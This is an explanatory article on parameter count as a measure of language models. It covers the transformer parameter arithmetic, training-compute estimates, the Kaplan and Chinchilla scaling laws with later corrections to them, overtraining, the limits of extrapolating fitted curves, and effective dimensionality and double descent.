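# Parameter Count as a Metric for Forecasting and Regulating AI

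## What a parameter count measures

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and they then stay fixed while people use it. The parameter count, usually written N, is the length of the list. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to People's Daily (2026, *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布*). Developers, journalists and forecasters have long used the count as shorthand for how capable or costly a model is, and some legal texts mention it.

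Someone who is told that a model has a trillion parameters can estimate its file size fairly well. If they also know how the model uses its parameters, they can infer something about the cost of running it. They have probably learned less about what the model can do than the speaker meant to convey.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss measures the error in those predictions, and lower is better. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. A benchmark is a fixed set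 of test problems with a scoring rule, such as a mathematics exam. Loss and benchmark scores measure how well a model works, while the parameter count describes how it was built.

A dense model uses all or nearly all of its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters for others to download.

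### Where the number comes from

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which tokens pass through a stack of similarly built layers. The layers represent each token as a row of numbers, and the length of that row is the model's width. Each layer has an attention part, which lets each token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately.

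Both parts consist mainly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of parameters, so counting parameters means adding up the areas of the tables. In the standard design, attention uses four square matrices, each as wide and as tall as the model's width. That makes 4 × width² parameters. The feed-forward part stretches each row to four times its length with one matrix and shrinks it back with another, which adds 2 × 4 × width², or 8 × width². Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the resulting rule:

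N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The rule leaves out the embeddings and small items such as biases. The embeddings consist of a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a row of numbers and, in models of GPT-3's design, a second table that marks each token's position in the text.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and it accepts 2,048 tokens at once. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, the sum comes out like this:

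| Component | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 × 96 × 12,288² | 58.0 billion |
| Feed-forward | 8 × 96 × 12,288² | 116.0 billion |
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 12,288 | 0.62 billion |
| Position embeddings | 2,048 × 12,288 | 0.03 billion |
| Total | | 174.6 billion |

The layers alone contain about 174 billion parameters. The total matches the 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues used in their compute calculations, which is usually rounded to 175 billion.

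Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a model this large but a substantial share in a small one. The smallest model in the GPT-3 family has 12 layers and a width of 768. The same arithmetic gives 85 million parameters in its layers and 40 million in its embeddings, so embeddings make up about a third of its 125 million parameters. This is one reason the meaning of N varies between papers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings because the relation between size and loss was cleaner without them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the later and equally influential Chinchilla study included them.

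The multiplier of 12 also depends on the model's design. Many newer models, including Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, use a feed-forward part with three matrices instead of two. If the designers keep the fourfold stretch, the multiplier rises to 16. They usually adjust the dimensions to keep the total parameter count the same, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind.

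A shallow, wide model may have as many parameters as a deep, narrow one. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether shape makes a large difference to performance by training models of different shapes while holding the number of non-embedding parameters roughly fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Among dense transformers trained in the same way on the same text, parameter count therefore accounted for most of the architecture's effect on performance. However, two models from different companies seldom meet those conditions.

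### From parameters to computation

The count also gives a quick, three-step estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model. Analysts measure that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter in its matrices by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. A forward pass, the run from input to prediction, therefore takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters.

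Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. For each matrix, one calculation finds how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter, and another finds how it would respond to a change in the matrix's inputs, which is used in the backward pass through the preceding layer. Each of these two calculations is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass and takes another 2 operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token.

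Together the two passes cost 6N for each token. Multiply by the number of training tokens, D, and the total training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, that is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

Training compute depends on D as well as N, so estimating it from the parameter count alone means assuming a value for D. In Brown and colleagues' table of these calculations, two earlier language models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, both have 355 million parameters, but RoBERTa-Large's training run processed eight times as many tokens and so took eight times the compute. A GPT-3 variant with 2.7 billion parameters took only about 12% more compute than RoBERTa-Large, despite having more than seven times as many parameters.

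The formula assumes that a model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, and does little other arithmetic. It is inaccurate when either assumption is false. In T5, a Google model with separate halves for reading and writing, each token passes through only half of the parameters, so Brown and colleagues used a multiplier of 3 instead of 6. Mixture-of-experts models need a similar correction. The formula underestimates the computation in convolutional image models, because they apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture.

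For language models, the 6N estimate's most important failure is on long inputs. Attention compares tokens with one another, which requires arithmetic but no parameters. The work per token grows with the length of the input, while 6N stays the same. How To Scale Your Model derives the ratio of this extra work to the parameter-based work as roughly T/8W for a typical modern layer, where T is the input length in tokens and W is the width. At GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, the ratio is two or three per cent. For a model with a width of 8,192, the two kinds of work are equal at about 65,000 tokens, and at a million tokens the ratio would be about fifteen with standard attention.

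In practice, developers have done most of their training on much shorter texts, and the rule has held up well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues advise switching to more detailed formulas if developers start training mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

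### Four things the count stands for

People who quote a parameter count usually want to know something else, such as how much memory the model needs, how much computation it uses to process a token, how much information it could store, or how capable it is. The count relates to each of these differently.

Memory is the simplest quantity to estimate from a parameter count. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, notes in its guide to transformer arithmetic that people describe models by their parameters, but what fits on a given machine depends on bytes. A parameter stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so a trillion of them take two terabytes. At 4 bits each, the same trillion take half a terabyte, which lowers the hardware cost. A running model also needs memory for the intermediate results it keeps for every token it has read, so longer texts require more. How To Scale Your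 Model gives the example of a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. At 8 bits per number, these stored results take up 8 gigabytes for an input of about 8,000 tokens, though designers have ways of shrinking them.

By the argument above, a dense model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of operations depends on the parameters used for that token, which may be a small part of the total.

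A model's parameters set a hard upper limit on how much information it can store. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 16 trillion bits. Finding out how much of that capacity training fills takes experiments. Brown and colleagues offered early evidence that size affects how much a model stores. They asked GPT-3 and its smaller relatives trivia questions without letting them look anything up, and accuracy rose smoothly with the number of parameters. They suggested that capacity possibly translates directly into knowledge absorbed. Size is the natural explanation because all the models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, but the experiment measured correct answers rather than stored bits.

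In a dense model at a fixed precision, memory, compute per token and storage capacity all grow in proportion to the parameter count, N, so N can reasonably stand for all three. Outside that case, they no longer scale together. Using fewer bits per parameter reduces memory without changing N. Adding sub-networks that most tokens skip raises N and the memory needed but barely changes the compute per token.

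Capability, by contrast, cannot be calculated from the parameter count. At the start of training, a model's parameters are random numbers and its output is gibberish, but it already has its full parameter count and needs as much memory and computation to run as the finished model will. Whatever ability it acquires comes from training, so a claim that a larger model is more capable needs evidence about how both models were trained or, better, a test of both.

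Within a single family of models, where the developer changes the size and little else, larger models have generally performed better. But a smaller model can outperform a larger one from another family. The GPT-3 paper reports an example from a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, the GPT-3 variant with 2.7 billion parameters scored higher than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and had held the record.

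Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, compares Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with xAI's Grok 4, which it lists at 3 trillion. It calls their results comparable on several benchmarks, including a 2025 high-school mathematics competition. That description is generous, since the report's own chart for the competition shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, which means the smaller model got about three times as many problems wrong. Still, the difference in scores is modest for models whose parameter counts differ by a factor of more than ninety, and nobody could have worked out its size from the two counts.

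### How the number became a headline

For several years, parameter count was a decent guide to progress, which is largely why people kept using it. It was a single public number that rose as results improved. Brown and colleagues traced the growth of transformer language models from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion, with improvements at every step. GPT-3 was then ten times as large as the biggest of these. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that merely scaling up had produced new abilities. The training text received less attention, but it had also grown, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3, according to the same summary.

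Journalists and developers still use parameter counts to describe AI models, at least Chinese ones. In the South China Morning Post, Chang (2026) used the count to describe China's AI industry as a whole, in an article titled *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. At the launch of Kimi K3, a Moonshot representative told People's Daily that more parameters mean a higher ceiling on capability, and likened them to the connections in a human brain. A model can still perform far below that ceiling.

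Stanford HAI finds that reported parameter counts stayed near one trillion for three years. It says this probably understates the real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate by other means, kept rising over the same period.

Parameter counts are one of several things that AI companies now disclose less often. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that the average had fallen from 58 points to 40 in a year. It used many rewritten criteria and a different set of companies from the year before, which may explain some of the fall. Still, it also found companies that had stopped disclosing facts they once published. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters,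 but outsiders have to infer the size of a closed model from indirect signs, such as how many obscure facts it can recall.

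## Parameters, data and loss in scaling laws

Evidence supported the habit of judging language models by their size. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, training data or training compute. The best-known law of 2020 implied that developers should mainly increase parameter count. Two years later, a larger set of experiments indicated that training data was just as important. Researchers have since debated why the two results differed and how far to trust such formulas beyond the models used to fit them.

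### Loss as a function of size

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Their training text was WebText2, a collection of 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained each model until its loss had almost stopped falling, so that a shortage of data or training time held back hardly any of them. Under those conditions loss followed a power law in N:

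L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion. The fit held over six orders of magnitude in N. Losses on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, were slightly higher but fell with size at nearly the same rate. N alone therefore predicted loss closely for one kind of model trained on plenty of one kind of text.

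Kaplan and colleagues also studied how best to allocate a fixed amount of training compute, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Because compute is roughly 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens for the same compute. But larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10% above the one it would eventually have reached. The best N grew as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text.

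Developers acted on this, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) on 300 billion tokens each, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) on 270 billion.

The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large N, because it lets loss fall towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues found that their laws for compute and data contradicted each other at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, released later the same year, used more than a third of that compute.

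### Adding the training data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training length for all their models. The DeepMind team gave each size several lengths, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

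1. They followed models of fixed sizes through training and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best N grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size at the bottom of each curve. The exponent was 0.49.
3. They fitted a formula for loss to all the final results. The exponent was 0.46.

An exponent of 0.50 means that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. If compute increases a thousandfold, the model should be about 155 times as large under Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and about 32 times as large under an exponent of 0.50.

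The formula from the third method is the one that later work has mostly used:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

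The DeepMind team tested their result by training a new model, Chinchilla, on roughly Gopher's compute budget but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
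| Data term, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.09. Gopher's size term is already so small that more parameters could hardly lower its loss. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, slightly higher than Chinchilla's.

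Tests of the real models confirmed this. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%, and Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects. Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test text.

Chinchilla's training also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. These changes clearly helped in a test on a model with 680 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a smaller experiment. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's law recommended 4.7 billion parameters and the new analysis recommended 2.9 billion. They trained a model of about each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

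### A correction to the constants

The third method had an error. The best division of compute follows from the formula. Raising N by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of α × A/N^α. On a fixed budget, it also reduces the number of tokens by 1%, which raises the loss by about 1% of β × B/D^β. At the best division these effects cancel, so α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for the first product and 0.046 for the second. According to the formula, then, Chinchilla had too many parameters and too little text, although it was supposed to be optimal.

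Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. The researchers, at the forecasting group Epoch AI, recovered about 240 of the data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, and then fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The Chinchilla paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The Chinchilla team later confirmed that its fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. Early stopping also explains why the paper's confidence interval for the exponent was so narrow, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000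 training runs.

With the new constants, the two products for Chinchilla are almost equal, at 0.028 each. The published fit implies about 70 training tokens per parameter at this scale, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used and its other two methods supported.

The corrected formula still predicts a lower loss for the smaller model, but the gap is narrower, with 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. The claim about infinite size no longer holds, because under the corrected formula a model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla if it had about 2.2 trillion parameters. More parameters can therefore make up for less training text, but it takes a great many of them.

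### Which parameters to count

Kaplan's exponent was 0.73 and Chinchilla's about 0.50, a difference that the fitting error does not explain. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for making adjustments smaller as training goes on. Two studies in 2024 tested and rejected this explanation, and both found that the difference comes partly from how N is defined.

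*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research and Jinyeop Song of MIT, starts from the fact that Kaplan left embeddings out of the parameter count, while Chinchilla included them. Embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models, so leaving them out overstates how much models grow. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the total count rises about 1,400-fold and the non-embedding count about 2,050-fold.

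Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's loss formula in terms of non-embedding parameters and simulated training runs at the model sizes Kaplan had used. These gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. So if Chinchilla's law were true, a researcher who counted parameters and chose model sizes as Kaplan did would still have reported roughly Kaplan's result. Pearce and Song then trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters in these runs gave an exponent of 0.49, while leaving out embeddings gave 0.74.

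Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets, then changed one feature at a time over more than 900 training runs. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan had measured directly. The better-known 0.73 was adjusted because the small models had processed too many tokens per update.

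| Set-up (changes accumulate) | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to training length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size (without decay) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's count omitted the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer uses computation on each token, so the count missed most of the computation in the smallest models. Kaplan also raised the learning rate from zero over about the first 1.6 billion tokens of training for every model, a phase called warmup. Some small models should have finished training before warmup ended, so they appeared to need more text than they did.

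The two explanations differ over how much it matters how parameters are counted. Pearce and Song treat counting as the main cause of the gap, and found that the training schedule made little difference once each model had a suitable learning rate. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the count closed 40% to 50% of the gap, and that changes to warmup and tuning closed most of the rest. Pearce and Song corrected the count by including every embedding, whereas Porian and colleagues added only the last layer and still left out the input embedding table, which takes almost no arithmetic to use.

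Porian and colleagues have the stronger experimental evidence. They used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's small runs, and they reproduced both of Kaplan's figures, 0.88 and 0.73. But the simulation shows that the way parameters are counted could alone have produced a figure near 0.73. Both accounts imply that the problem comes from fitting a law to small models, because in large ones the embeddings are negligible and a fixed warmup is short compared with the run.

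Chinchilla's parameter counts are not entirely clear either. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 models from their published dimensions. The standard formula gave a different count from the reported one for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Yet the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the best ratio changed but its trend with compute did not. Adding the same number to every count, which is roughly what including embeddings does, made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. A forecaster can therefore tolerate a count that is wrong by a constant percentage much better than one that is wrong mainly for small models.

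### Training small models for longer

Chinchilla's ratio minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards. Since that cost grows with N, a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to choose a smaller model and train it on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data. This practice is known as overtraining. The name is a little misleading because the model keeps improving, though more slowly than a larger model would for the same training compute.

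The corrected formula shows why this is attractive. A model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would reach the same predicted loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but processing each token for users would take half as much. This saving would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

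More training text can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. A model with 7 billion parameters has a size term of 0.18, which is larger than Chinchilla's size and data terms combined. Under the formula, no amount of text of the same kind would bring that model's loss down to Chinchilla's.

The number of training tokens per parameter has changed greatly since 2020. The table combines figures from Hoffmann and colleagues with figures for two models from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

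| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 351 |

By 2024, almost all new models with about 7 billion parameters were trained at well above Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Very large models exceeded it by less. The training compute of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 implies roughly 39 tokens per parameter. Outsiders cannot calculate the ratio for the leading closed models whose sizes remain secret.

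Chinchilla and Llama 3 70B have the same parameter count, but Llama 3 was trained on more than ten times as many tokens. A chart of model sizes over time would show them at the same height.

### What has to stay fixed

Parameter count predicts loss only when several other things are fixed or known, including the amount of training data and the kind of network. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at equal parameter counts. The LSTMs did as well on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones, where a model has to use more of the preceding text.

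The training procedure also matters, especially in small models. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered these models' loss by as much as 0.5, many times the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

The constants depend on the vocabulary, so losses are not directly comparable between models that divide text into different tokens. The quality of the text may also change the optimal number of parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at DeepSeek which found that better data favoured larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues used one of the same datasets but did not see the effect, and suspect that DeepSeek's run had repeated some of its text. The Chinchilla team got exponents of 0.50 on a set of web pages and 0.53 on computer code, so the basic result does not seem to depend much on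 the type of text, at least when there is enough of it to avoid repetition.

### How far the formulas extrapolate

Even with all of this held fixed, a formula that fits small models well may predict large ones badly. Chinchilla's formula adds a size term to a data term, which implies that the benefit of more parameters is the same however much text there is. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large grids of training runs at Meta and found it false. Increasing parameters and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but wrong by up to several per cent at the corners, where models had very little text for their size or, like overtrained models, a great deal. That error is as large as the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

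Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power, k, which they fit along with the other constants:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On Meta's own grid, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on runs larger than any used in the fit. There were only three such runs, though, and on seven larger runs from the other grid the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas also differ by a factor of about 100 on the best number of tokens per parameter at the scale of the largest training runs. The familiar figure of 20 is therefore much less certain at that scale than for the models DeepMind tested.

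Small pilot runs can still mislead, as Kaplan's did. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.67 from a small pilot sample, 0.56 after trimming that sample, and 0.48 from the full sample. Other recent papers criticize the fitting itself. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that fitting a parabola to each compute budget introduces systematic biases, because the true curve is only approximately a parabola near its lowest point. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that a small neural network fits scaling data significantly better than Chinchilla's formula, and notes that the formula has little theory behind it.

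Extrapolation can work well in favourable conditions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models trained on records of particle collisions, then trained five larger models using up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The law predicted the loss of all five to within 1%. But these models belonged to one family and trained on one dataset, whereas language models have historically been much more varied.

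In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show that a forecast from a single fitted curve can be much more uncertain than it looks. They fitted Chinchilla's formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. Then they searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, at 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, because the usual procedure often stops short of the best available match. But in a test on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of parameter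 count, so a 75-fold difference in compute means an almost ninefold difference in the model size needed. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasters report the range of predictions from all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one.

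## Effective dimensionality: how many parameters the data determine

Scaling laws count every parameter equally, even though the training data often do not determine a parameter's value. Suppose a model predicts y = a × b × x, and in the data y is always six times x. Any a and b whose product is 6 fit perfectly, such as 2 and 3 or 0.1 and 60. The model has two parameters, but only their product affects its predictions, so it has one degree of freedom.

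Large networks have this kind of redundancy in a vast number of directions. Researchers have tried to count only the directions that the data determine, partly to explain why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still work well on new data.

### The old rule and double descent

Statisticians had good reason to treat parameter count as a measure of complexity. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points, even if the points contain measurement errors. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data should fall while the added parameters help it capture real patterns, then rise once they lead it to fit noise. Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models since the 1970s, therefore adds a fixed penalty for every parameter.

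Neural networks do not follow this rule. They can have enough parameters to memorize randomly labelled data, yet larger ones often do better on new data. Peter Bartlett offered a possible reason in 1998, when he proved that certain networks have an upper limit on their error that depends on the size of their weights, not their number. By that standard, a network with many small weights can be simpler than one with a few large weights.

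In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues combined the old rule and the newer experience in a single curve, which they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data perfectly.

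In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers and in transformers that translate text. In one experiment, they gave 15% of the training pictures wrong labels and trained ResNet18, a standard image network, at many widths. Test error peaked in networks just wide enough to fit the training set. Their explanation is that such a network has effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting the wrong labels ruins its predictions on other data. A larger network has many ways to fit the same training set, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without harming its other predictions.

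The threshold depends on the data and the length of training as well as on the network. A large network can pass through it by training for longer. More data moves the peak towards larger models, so some of the translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore proposed measuring complexity by the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error.

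The peak was largest when the training labels contained errors, and without those errors it often flattened into a plateau. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* adds that the pattern appears when developers use neither early stopping nor regularization, two common ways to reduce overfitting. Large language models seldom come near the threshold, because their loss stays far above zero throughout ordinary training. That is probably why the scaling-law curves fall smoothly.

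### Counting directions by curvature

One can picture the loss as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. Training ends near the bottom of a valley. The data determine a combination of parameters if the ground rises steeply in the corresponding direction from there, but not if it stays flat.

The Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions, as many as there are parameters. If the loss is half the squared error and the average of x² is 1, the eigenvalues for the model y = a × b × x at a = 2 and b = 3 are 13 and 0.

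Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a formula that David MacKay had applied to neural networks in 1992:

effective dimensionality = sum of λ / (λ + α) over all eigenvalues λ

The constant α, which has nothing to do with the exponent in Chinchilla's formula, sets how much curvature counts as a lot. In MacKay's Bayesian interpretation, it represents how firmly prior assumptions fix the parameters before any data arrive. Each fraction is then the share of the certainty about one direction that comes from the data. A model with four parameters and α = 1 might give:

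| Eigenvalue λ | λ / (λ + 1) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Effective dimensionality | 2.41 |

The data determine about 2.4 of the four dimensions. This number would be 2.99 with α = 0.1 and 1.50 with α = 10, so it means little without the value of α.

Maddox and colleagues tested whether flat directions are redundant, using a network with 2,181 parameters that classifies points on a spiral. They moved its parameters by half the length of the parameter vector within the 500 flattest directions, and the network still gave every point the same label. A move about a hundred times smaller within the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

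They then trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Among the networks that fitted the training data closely, the wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and lower loss on new photographs (test loss). The correlation between effective dimensionality and test loss was 0.94, even though they calculated effective dimensionality from the training data alone. In a second experiment they varied both width and depth. Networks with the same number of parameters had quite different test losses, and the wide, shallow ones tended to overfit. The correlation between effective dimensionality and test loss was 0.93.

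These results show that parameter count is a poor guide among networks that fit their training data equally well, but they are weaker evidence that curvature should replace it. In the same comparison, the logarithm of the path-norm, a measure based on the size of the weights, did as well as the curvature measure on test loss (0.94) and better on test error (0.98, against 0.92). Maddox and colleagues point out that they tried many variants before finding one that worked, and that the path-norm does not explain why a network should do well. Still, the result fits Bartlett's idea that the size of the weights matters.

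*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found similar compression inside networks. It tracked the effective rank of their internal features, roughly the number of independent patterns they contain. This rank fell sharply during training, and it fell further in networks with more parameters, by a factor of up to 300 in the largest fully connected network.

### A dispute about the horizontal axis

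In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) question whether some double-descent curves show an effect of parameter count at all. They reanalysed experiments in which Belkin's team used methods other than neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average outcome in each. The team first added leaves to a single tree. When the tree could grow no further, they averaged over more trees to add parameters, so the horizontal axis then showed the number of trees instead of the number of leaves.

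Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, and neither produced double descent. They could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

In linear regression the switch is harder to see. When there are more features than the n data points, many solutions fit exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. Curth and colleagues prove that this amounts to fitting only n coefficients. Adding more features improves the inputs to those coefficients but does not increase how many coefficients the data determine. The researchers then replaced the raw parameter count with a measure of how many parameters a method effectively uses when it predicts unseen cases. All the curves returned to the traditional U shape when plotted against that measure.

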